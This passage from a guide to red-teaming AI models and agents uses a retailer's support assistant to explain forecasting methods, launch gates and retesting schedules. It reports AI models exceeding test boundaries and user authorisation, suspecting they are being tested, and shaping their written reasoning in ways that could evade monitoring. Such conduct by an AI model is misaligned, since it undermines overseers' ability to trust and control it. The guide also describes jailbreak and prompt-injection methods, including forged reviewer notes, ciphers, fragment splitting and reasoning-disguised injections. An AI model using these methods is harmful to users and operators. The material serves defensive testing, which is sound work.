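Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst request will be among many that nobody has tested yet. Their method has four steps:

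1. For each request in a small test set, estimate the probability p that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests. With a line fitted to 900 requests, for example, read off the score that only one request in 90,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

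Step 3 relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow one of a few standard patterns, one of which gives a straight line.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Across all the sample sizes they tried, including some as small as 100 requests, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time with their method, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

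They also forecast the chance that at least one of n requests will produce the behaviour. For this they multiply the separate chances of failure:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts with a different probability for each request, so it avoids the error of averaging first.

The accuracy figures come mostly from experiments in which Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because that took less computation than judging whole replies. The line depends on only ten requests, so a different sample can shift the forecast. The forecast also assumes that later requests are of the same kind as the tested ones, and the simulated attackers wrote theirs in advance without adapting to the model. The retailer could use such a forecast for customers who innocently ask about the recalled heater, but not to predict what a determined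 fraudster will achieve.

### Time to first success

Some results are easier to understand as time than as a rate. Time to first success is the number of attempts, or hours of work, an attacker needs to make one attack work. For the order record, it was four days and 308 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the average would be 1/p attempts. At a rate of 0.5%, attackers would need 200 attempts on average, and half would succeed within 139.

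Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from the 2025 competition and ran them against 19 models. A single query caused violations for 20% to 60% of the harmful behaviours they tested, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 queries per behaviour, most models had failed on nearly all of them. But the attacks had already worked against at least one model, so the figures are a rough measure of how quickly an attacker with a good collection of attacks can succeed, and someone starting without one would need longer.

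Failed attempts make this measure easy to misreport. Suppose five teams each have ten days, three of them succeed after three, four and six days, and two never do. The average for the successful teams is 4.3 days, but that figure leaves out the two teams that failed. The median for all five is six days, and it doesn't depend on how long the other two would have needed. The median of 58 queries for the search attack on GPT-5 Mini likewise covers only successful searches, and including the failed ones would raise it.

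Time to first success stops measuring an attacker's effort once somebody shares the attack. A criminal who bought the text of the fraudulent e-mail would skip the four days of work.

### When the judge is wrong

If an AI model judges the replies about the recalled heater, it will miss some dangerous ones and flag some safe ones. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate it reports is then:

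reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for the true rate gives:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the retailer uses an AI judge in the harmful-advice exercise, and it flags 18 replies from 300 chats as dangerous, or 6%. Staff have already compared the judge's decisions with their own on a separate set of replies, where it flagged 90% of the dangerous ones and 4% of the safe ones. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or 2.3%. That is about seven dangerous replies, so most of the 18 flags were probably false alarms.

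The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f. If the judge flags 6% of safe replies, the corrected rate falls to zero, and staff who found four false alarms among 100 safe replies couldn't confidently rule out 6%. A better approach is to read the 18 flagged replies by hand, which takes a few minutes, and to check a sample of the others for dangerous replies the judge missed.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. In the study by Angell and colleagues, an AI judge assessed 10,000 replies to each request. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B produced a flagged reply, so the judge's false alarms on that model must have been much rarer than one in 10,000. Unless the judge was far less accurate on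 Llama's replies, false alarms can't account for most of Llama's 74%.

Dziemian and colleagues used both a program and an AI judge in most of their scenarios. The program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by matching the agent's tool calls against a target. The AI judge scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack passed only if every score was above 7. They based that threshold on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data, and another reasonable threshold would have given a somewhat different total. They also counted any success that a participant never submitted for judging as a failed attempt.

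In the 2025 competition, AI judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and experts from the British and American AI institutes reviewed appeals. Participants had little reason to appeal a success that had earned them credit, so the reviews probably corrected more successes that the judges had missed than failures they had wrongly counted as successes. Zou and colleagues later used a stricter AI judge to filter the attacks for their benchmark.

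### Figures for models in late 2026

Gray Swan held its latest competition from November 16 to 27, 2026, with 24 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is similar to the range of 0.5% to 8.5% in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, but the targets and attackers have changed. Gray Swan now counts each user message as an attempt, so an attack that succeeds on the fifth message counts as one success in five attempts.

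Gray Swan also runs fixed benchmarks on new models. Two of them measure how often a jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons within one attempt:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for single attempts, but a persistent attacker would try repeatedly. For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 13% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This estimate is rough because some attacks are far more likely to work than others and a real attacker would adapt.

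Progress on one measure doesn't guarantee progress on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. But when tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Such figures are useful for comparing models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that leading models differed sharply and that more capable models were not uniformly more secure. The retailer could use public results to avoid a weak model, but not to estimate the risk to its own assistant. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, asked suppliers to turn off their additional filters, and such safeguards can greatly affect the results. In Anthropic's tests of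 browser agents, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%.

On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that raises the same problem of comparison. The index combines five evaluations into one score that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and, with less weight, for answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs models with downloadable weights locally, without separate safety filters. This makes sense for imitating an attacker, who can download an open model and leave the filters off. A retailer that adds its own filters to an open model should expect its system to behave differently from the model in the index.

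## Testing before launch: the order of tests and the decision to release

The red team in the order-record exercise found a flaw that customers were already exposed to, because the live assistant shared it. Testing before launch avoids that exposure, provided the plan leaves time for repairs. Suppose, then, that the retailer hasn't launched the example assistant yet and has 12 weeks to prepare it. (The retailer's calendar, costs and results in this section are invented.)

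### Planning backwards from the launch date

The retailer wants all its customers to have the assistant by the end of week 12. It reserves that last week for a limited release to 5% of customers, so that any fault the testers missed affects few people. In a week 11 trial, the assistant reads real messages, but the system only records the replies and refunds the assistant would have issued. Both steps involve real customers, so managers must decide by the end of week 10 whether the assistant is ready for them. This decision point is the launch gate, where test results can delay or stop a release.

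The managers need results for the repaired system, so the retest is in week 10, after the repairs in weeks 8 and 9. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises planners to allow enough time because a successful attack may force them to modify the system.

The two objective-based exercises, on order records and refunds, therefore have to end by week 7. They shouldn't start much earlier, because an attack chain depends on the system's exact tools, instructions and permissions. A developer who adds a tool in week 8 may open a route the red team had no chance to try. The retailer stops adding features at the end of week 4 for this reason, and after that engineers make only the changes that findings require.

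Checklist tests can start on an unfinished version, since many entries concern one component at a time. For example, a tester can examine the refund tool's permissions before anyone has connected the e-mail channel. The institute suggests coordinating red teaming with the ordinary software tests of single units, connected parts and the whole system. Fixing the simple faults in weeks 3 and 4 also saves the outside attackers from spending expensive days finding them.

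That leaves weeks 1 and 2 for analyzing the design from an attacker's point of view. There is no system to attack yet, but the attack planner can study a diagram and work out what a stranger's e-mail could trigger. The institute recommends starting this analysis in the planning phase to limit rework and prevent delays. Here, the planner would notice that the lookup tool opens any order and relies on the model to check identity. An engineer could add an ownership check to the design in two days.

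| Weeks | Work | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Analyse the design; write the objectives and the rules for the launch gate | 12 (attack planner 5, engineers 4, refunds specialist 3) |
| 3–4 | Checklist test, simple repairs, test copy | 20 (tester 10, engineers 10) |
| 5–6 | Order-record exercise | 28 (two outside attackers 20, engineer 5, exercise manager 3) |
| 7 | Refund exercise | 15 (two outside attackers 10, refunds specialist 3, engineer 2) |
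| 8–9 | Repairs | 24 (engineers) |
| 10 | Retest; launch gate on Friday | 11 (two outside attackers 8, engineer 2, managers 1) |
| 11 | Trial without live actions | 10 (support staff) |
| 12 | Limited release | 8 (support staff 5, engineer 3) |
| **Total** | | **128** |

The outside attackers account for only 38 of the 128 days. A retailer that budgets for them but not for the engineers will get a good report in week 8 but have no one to act on it.

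The institute wants red teaming before release to cover the whole system, not just particular components or attacks. Testing two objectives can't cover the whole system, although the checklist test covers some of what they miss. The institute also recommends that experts in the relevant business check the system before release. For the example assistant, someone who handles product recalls should read its safety advice.

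### Starting two weeks before launch

Suppose instead that the retailer skips the design analysis and begins its only exercise in week 11. On Thursday, the red team obtains a stranger's order record. The cause is the missing ownership check, but several finished features now call the lookup tool without passing it the customer's identity. Two engineers need four weeks to change them all, so adding the check takes 40 staff days instead of the two it would have taken at the design stage. The retest, the trial and the limited release take three more weeks. All customers get the assistant at the end of week 18, six weeks late.

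If the managers won't wait, they can launch on time without the lookup tool. The assistant would answer questions about shop policy and pass questions about orders to employees. The retailer would lose much of what it paid for, but customers' records would be safe from this attack.

Their worst choice is to filter out the wording of the red team's e-mail, launch with everything switched on and promise a proper repair later, though this will look attractive with a launch date days away. In the earlier example of such a filter, 17 of 40 reworded e-mails still obtained the record.

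### Outside testers and early versions

Large AI developers have also let outsiders attack versions of their models that were far from final. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how they tested successive snapshots of the model, at different stages of training and safety work, for several months before deployment. According to the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), as quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the testing ran from early March to late June. OpenAI launched the model on May 13, so about ten weeks of testing came before the launch and the rest came after.

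Successive snapshots let testers check whether a fault survives into the next version. But a result for an early snapshot may not hold for the released model, so testers have to repeat the test to confirm it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a closer arrangement. Teams from the two government institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. They did so before and after the company deployed models such as Claude Opus 4, and had much more to work with than an ordinary user:

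- **Prototypes of the safeguards**, which they could attack before Anthropic put them into service.
- **Versions of the model with different levels of protection**, from none to all. Testers could first develop an attack on the bare model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences.
- **Internal documents**, including the design of the safeguards, known weaknesses and the exact requests that Anthropic prohibits.
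- **The classifiers' scores.** An ordinary attacker usually learns only whether a message got through, while a score can show whether a new wording came closer than the last one.

The testers found that they could get material past the classifiers by adding a false note saying a human had already reviewed it. The retailer's red team used a similar trick to make an identity check look complete. Other attacks put harmful requests into cipher or split them into harmless-looking fragments. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. But it restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different forbidden requests, because a patch would have left similar attacks open. Few companies could restructure their safeguards in the last week before a launch.

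Anthropic says the deeper access led to more sophisticated findings. That is plausible, but its account includes no comparison with a similar team that had less access.

Anthropic had earlier opened a prototype to the public. HackerOne, the security company that helped run the event, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 people took part between February 3 and 10, 2025, attacking a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. Each of the challenge's eight levels required participants to get an answer to a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants held more than 300,000 chats, an average of nearly 900 each.

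Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two combined several jailbreaks. A rule against launching with a known universal jailbreak would have blocked this version. Because this was a demonstration, Anthropic could study the winning methods before relying on the classifiers in a new product. Anthropic values public programmes, including ongoing reward schemes, for the number and variety of reports they produce, and uses specialist teams for subtler attacks.

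### Setting the launch gate

Before testing starts, the retailer writes down which results will block the release and who may accept a remaining risk:

| Result at the end of week 10 | Consequence | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The red team obtains an order record or a forbidden refund, even once | No release | Nobody |
| The lookup tool opens the wrong customer's order, even if no reply goes out | No release with the tool switched on | Nobody |
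| The assistant gives one dangerous answer in 300 chats about recalled products | No release until engineers repair it and it passes 300 new chats | Nobody |
| The assistant rejects more than one of 30 legitimate refund requests | An employee reviews every rejection | Head of customer service |
| A medium checklist finding remains open | Release with a fixed repair date | System owner |
| The team has not finished a planned test | Counts as a failed test | A senior manager outside the project |

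The second row concerns an event that harms no customer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents and recommends judging them by process as well as outcome, with measures such as how often an agent violates a constraint and how complete its logs are. A gate that counted only stolen records would have missed draft 29 of the red team's e-mail, which got the agent to open a stranger's order nine drafts before the attack succeeded.

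The system owner can accept only minor risks, because a delay counts against them personally. Whoever accepts a risk should sign for it and record the reason, the temporary protection and the date the acceptance expires. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants management to approve the repair plan and suggests that management review progress at later meetings. Management should review accepted risks at the same meetings, or people will forget that the acceptance was meant to be temporary.

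Managers should also understand what a numerical threshold will let through. By the formula for repeated attempts, an assistant that gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of chats passes a set of 300 with probability (1 − p)^300. If the team may run up to five sets and needs only one clean one, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − (1 − p)^300)^5:

| True rate of dangerous answers | Passes a single set | Passes at least one of five sets |
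|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 72% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% |

An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 chats fails the test about a quarter of the time, and its owner will be tempted to blame bad luck and ask for another run. If managers agree each time, an assistant with ten times that failure rate has a 22% chance of passing within five runs. They therefore need to fix the number of runs as well as the threshold before testing. At that stage they can still debate whether 300 chats are too few or whether blocking a launch over one failure is too strict, but once the result is in, everybody knows which rule would allow the launch.

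Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. So the company's own leaders accept the remaining risk, and the word "sufficiently" gives them a good deal of discretion.

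Some of the tests behind these classifications have numerical thresholds, and the result can depend on how the developer counts refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model knows the answer. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score was 90%. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry after it exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for that level.

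Astra also became OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed the release earlier in the year because of this ability. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. In the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users.

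OpenAI had also required Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before its own employees could use it. A period of restricted use followed before the company made the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. This makes sense because a model that can break into computers could do damage before any customer has access. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners, so even a pre-launch test needs a well-isolated environment.

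### A trial without live actions

If the example assistant passes the gate, it spends week 11 reading copies of e-mails while employees answer the originals. The lookup tool opens real orders, because the assistant needs them to write sensible replies. The refund tool records the amount and reports a payment without making one, and the mail server stores the replies without sending them. Two support employees then compare the assistant's decisions with their colleagues'.

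Suppose that in 600 e-mails, the assistant would have paid 41 refunds and the staff paid 38. Although the totals are close, five of the assistant's refunds break the policy, and it missed two that customers were owed. None of the customers was trying to cheat, so a red team might never have written such e-mails.

OpenAI ran a similar test on a larger scale. It simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and looked for behaviour that went beyond what the user had authorised. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this result mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers set different tasks. The simulation also didn't fully reproduce real working conditions. In 8.8% of the tasks examined, Astra's written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 0.75%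 in the original traffic, which came from several models.

A trial like this can't show how people respond to the assistant, because the retailer's customers never see its replies. Nobody argues with it, and a fraudster can't learn from a failed attempt. The retailer can learn some of this from the limited release in week 12. It chooses the 5% of customers at random, has an employee approve any refund above $50, and gives the support manager a switch that turns the refund tool off. Five percent of customers may still include a fraudster, so the limited release has to come after the red team's exercises and can't replace them.

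### Days or weeks for outside testers

The example calendar gives its outside attackers three weeks for the exercises and four days each for the retest. Testers of the most capable models released in 2026 have often had less time. The table uses figures from system cards, two of them quoted by miclchen:

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
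| | CAISI | One week |
| | Apollo Research | Not stated; no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | UK AI Security Institute | "Limited"; some tests unfinished |

These cases may not be typical, since many system cards don't give dates. Some testing periods are longer. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, spent three weeks testing GPT-5 in 2025. Under an EU code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks.

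Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. A tester with a few days can run existing tests but may be unable to design one for something new in the model. A short testing period also weakens adaptive attacks, because the attacker needs time to learn from failures.

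With Astra, the UK AI Security Institute completed four tests relevant to whether people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. It found that in 93% of samples Astra could follow instructions about what that reasoning should contain, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran out of time to test Astra as an agent, so it couldn't establish whether the model would evade monitoring in practice. Under the retailer's rules, an unfinished test would have counted as a failure unless a senior manager accepted the risk. OpenAI released the model and published the limitation.

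In April 2025, critics were already complaining about short testing periods. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI gave evaluators days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this "reckless". According to TechBriefly (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The Decoder reported that OpenAI also said it followed best practices and documented them openly.

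Developers can now do more testing in a day than in 2023. One part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra used about as much computing as 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. But OpenAI was testing its own product with its own attackers, so this can't replace an independent test.

More time doesn't make up for limited access either. Four private firms also tried to jailbreak Astra, and OpenAI showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own red teamers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that helped with developing cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. The two groups may have applied different criteria, but the firms' lack of success was weaker evidence that the safeguards worked than it first appeared.

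Outside testers can still find serious flaws. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that red teamers at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

### Who decides what outsiders may test

A developer can also refuse access altogether. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). In April, the institute had been the only government body outside the United States to test an earlier Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026). Without access before release, its testers cannot report a flaw before customers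 are exposed to it.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* raises the possibility that Anthropic made a single decision and hasn't changed its policy. A British government spokesperson told ITPro, for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that the institute still works with Anthropic and had tested Astra before its release the week before. Anthropic had not answered ITPro's request for comment. Even if it was a single decision, Newton-Rex's objection stands, because the institute could do nothing about it. The US also relies on a voluntary arrangement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a 2026 executive order that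 lets developers choose whether to give the government a preview of certain models.

Developers may also control what testers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with testers, who sign confidentiality agreements and must submit publications for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews these publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and that it never makes payment depend on the results. It also gives testers early versions of models, models with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, access to the model's private reasoning.

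Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. But a right to approve reports also lets a developer delay or block an embarrassing one, and readers can't tell how often that happens. A narrower clause would let the developer remove attack instructions and trade secrets but not the tester's conclusions.

The retailer has the same power over the firm it hires. It can give up some of that power by fixing the test dates in the contract and having the firm report to the senior manager who runs the launch gate, as well as to the system owner. If the owner hands over the test copy a week late, the gate should also move back a week.

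## Testing after launch: why one exercise goes out of date and how repeats are scheduled

By the end of week 12, all the retailer's customers have the example assistant. The managers approved the release on the strength of tests that describe the system as it stood in week 10. Those results lose value over time for four reasons: the system changes, attacks improve, people use the system differently, and the first exercise missed things. Each of these calls for a retest at a different moment. (The retailer's plans, costs and detection rates in this section are invented.)

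### The system changes

Developers change AI products frequently. Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent that OpenAI launched in October 2025, had three new versions between February 24 and March 10, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. One of them made the agent more persistent with tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of e-mails. An agent that reads 300 e-mails instead of stopping after 20 reads far more text from strangers, any of which could contain an injection. A test of the earlier version could have missed an attack because the agent stopped before reaching it.

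New features can also open new routes of attack. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a single phishing link could have let attackers use this ChatGPT feature to create malicious agents. Tests run before the feature existed could not have found this vulnerability.

Suppose the example assistant gets a tool for changing delivery addresses in its third month. A fraudster can now try to redirect a stranger's parcel, which neither original objective covers. The retailer should therefore retest whenever it changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions, data sources or filters, preferably before customers get the new version. It should also retest when it raises the refund limit, say from $200 to $1,000, because the larger refund makes existing attacks worth more effort, even though it makes no new ones possible.

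### Attacks improve

Even if a system doesn't change, attackers may find better ways to attack it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI attacker that the company trained for its own use. An early version of the attacker discovered a new class of prompt injection, which disguises the attacker's text as the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. A company that had tested a GPT-5.1 product before the technique was known could have received a good report even though the product was very vulnerable to it.

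OpenAI also had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The human testers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but criminals will probably have something comparable soon.

Better tools can also turn a weak attack into a strong one. Anthropic reports that government testers built a system that refines attacks automatically and used it to develop a fairly ineffective jailbreak into a universal one. The retailer should remember this when it records a partial success, such as the e-mail that opened a stranger's order but revealed only a delivery date.

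The event to watch for here is a new technique that could plausibly work on the system, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing it. At the retailer, a security engineer could read MITRE's monthly updates to ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques, and try anything relevant on the test copy within a week.

### Use changes

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that most AI applications were chatbots when Gray Swan opened its contest platform in September 2024. Companies now deploy agents that browse the web and act for their users, and an attacker can reach such an agent through hidden text on a website or an image in an online forum.

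People can also start using a product differently even if its software hasn't changed. Suppose customers start forwarding the example assistant whole threads of correspondence with delivery companies. The customers are honest, but the assistant now reads text from people who never wrote to the retailer, and the red team tested only e-mails sent directly by an attacker. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists "data drift" and "concept drift" among the reasons for testing again after release. Data drift is a change in what the system receives, as with the forwarded threads. Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input. For example, if a manufacturer recalls a heater in January, advice that was correct in December becomes dangerous.

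These changes are harder to notice than a software update because nobody decides to make them. The retailer could track the share of its e-mails that contain forwarded threads, attachments or a new language, and retest when any of these shares passes 5%. It should also retest when a new group starts using the assistant, such as shop staff who ask it to look up orders at the till.

### The first exercise was incomplete

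The last reason to repeat testing would apply even if the system, the attackers and the customers all stayed the same. Anthropic says that a single evaluation has value, but that sustained work lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses. It also says that the government testers kept finding weaknesses in its jailbreak filters after deployment.

OpenAI had a similar experience with its Atlas agent. It had worked on the agent's defences since long before launch, and human red teamers had attacked the agent. Two months after launch, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that an automated attacker had found strategies that did not appear in the human red teaming or in reports from outsiders.

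The assistant also reads the gift message on an order, but the retailer's red team never tried an attack through it. If such an attack works, it has worked since launch day, and no later event will draw attention to it. The only remedy is to test again on a fixed date. The retest should happen sooner if there is an incident, a near miss or a report from an outsider, because each is evidence that the first exercise missed something.

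### Four layers of testing

The retailer edits the assistant's instructions almost every week, and it can't spend 28 staff days on an order-record exercise each time. It therefore needs cheap tests that run often and expensive ones that run seldom:

| Layer | When | What happens | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regression suite** | After every change, before customers get it | Software replays past successful attacks and 30 legitimate refund requests | Minutes |
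| **Automated attacks** | Every week | An AI attacker writes new e-mails and chats aimed at each objective | Half a day to check the hits |
| **Full exercise** | At an interval set by risk | Human attackers pursue one objective by any permitted route | 28 days for order records, 15 for refunds |
| **Extra exercise** | After an incident or a major change | Human attackers concentrate on whatever failed or changed | Five to ten days |

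The retailer needs a rule for which changes are major, or product managers will tend to call their own changes minor. A change could count as major if it replaces the model, lets the model read text from a new source, lets the model take a new action, or removes a check that ordinary software performs. Under this rule, the retailer would need to run an extra exercise for the address tool but not for a friendlier greeting.

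Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests starting with tests every quarter for high-risk agents and twice a year for lower-risk ones, with further tests after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. Microsoft gives no data to support these intervals, so they are a rule of thumb. They apply to automated scans, which Microsoft sells a product to schedule, and not to weeks of work by human attackers. A retailer that runs automated attacks every week as its second layer already tests far more often than this, and may reasonably use the quarterly interval for its full exercises. For some organisations, a law or company policy sets a maximum interval.

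The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends periodic testing but doesn't suggest an interval. Its triggers for further testing include drift, more training of the model, changes to the system prompt, and security measures that an organisation adds or modifies after an update. It also recommends testing when new threats or unexpected problems arise, for example in a system that learns from its users' conversations.

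It is easy to overlook a new security measure as a reason to repeat the test, because people don't expect a defence to make a system less safe. But if the retailer installs a filter that removes suspicious sentences from e-mails before the assistant reads them, an attacker could write a message that becomes an injection only after the filter has cut out the middle.

The institute says that after release, an organisation can either test each subsystem in turn and then evaluate the whole system, or focus on a particular scenario, threat or attack method. The second approach is closer to an objective-based exercise and easier to fit into an ordinary quarter.

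Each layer has gaps that another must cover. A regression suite is least informative after a change of model. According to Zou, 15% to 50% of attacks that work on one model also work on others. If the retailer switches models, half or more of its stored attacks may stop working just because they were written for the old one. A clean result is then weak evidence that the new model resists attacks written for it, so the retailer needs new attacks.

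Microsoft recommends running the original scenarios along with any developed since the last test, and comparing the results over time. Microsoft calls it a security regression when an agent that passed every scenario at deployment fails new ones after a model update, but the update may not be the cause, because the old version might have failed them too. The retailer can check by running the new scenarios on both versions. If only the new version fails, the update caused the failures and the retailer can reverse it, but reversing it won't help if both fail, because the weakness is older.

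### How long a weakness stays open

Simple arithmetic shows what a shorter interval buys. Suppose the retailer repeats the order-record exercise every T days. Each exercise has a chance d of finding a particular weakness, and engineers then take F days to repair it. If the weakness arises at a random moment between two exercises, its average life has three parts:

1. **The wait for the next exercise.** This is anywhere from 0 to T days, so it averages T/2.
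2. **The extra wait if exercises miss it.** The first exercise misses the weakness with probability 1 − d, the first two both miss it with probability (1 − d)², and so on. Adding these up gives an average of (1 − d)/d misses, each of which costs another T days.
3. **The repair,** which takes F days.

The average exposure is therefore:

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d + F

With a detection chance of 60% and a repair time of 14 days, this gives:

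| Days between exercises | Wait for the next exercise | Extra wait from misses | Repair | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 14 | 49 days |
| 90 | 45 | 60 | 14 | 119 days |
| 180 | 90 | 120 | 14 | 224 days |
| 365 | 183 | 243 | 14 | 440 days |

Misses add more delay than the initial wait whenever d is below two thirds, so finding more weaknesses in each exercise can shorten the average as much as testing more often. If the retailer keeps the quarterly interval but hires attackers who find 80% of weaknesses, the average falls from 119 days to 82. Running twice as many exercises at the old detection rate would reduce it to 67 days, but the retailer would have to pay for the extra exercises.

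A weakness that was present at launch and that the first exercise missed lasts longer than average, because the next exercise is a full interval away. Its expected life is T/d + F, or 164 days with quarterly exercises.

Many weaknesses arise when somebody changes the system, and the retailer knows when that happens. If the red team tests immediately after the change, it finds the weakness at once with probability d, and only the repair time remains. Otherwise the weakness waits for the regular schedule as before. The average becomes:

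F + (1 − d) × (T/2 + T(1 − d)/d)

For quarterly exercises this is 14 + 0.4 × 105, or 56 days, less than half the original 119. With an exercise every 180 days, it is 98 days. So for weaknesses that come from changes, two scheduled exercises a year plus a test after each change do better than four scheduled exercises alone. Testing the change on a copy before release is better still, because customers are never exposed to the weaknesses it finds. The quarterly average then falls to 0.4 × 119, or 48 days.

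The formula assumes that an exercise takes no time, that every repair works and takes equally long, and that no customer, employee or later update removes the weakness first. It also measures only how long an attack is possible, not how much damage results. Attackers may never find the weakness, or a fraudster may find it on the first day and do most of the damage before the next exercise.

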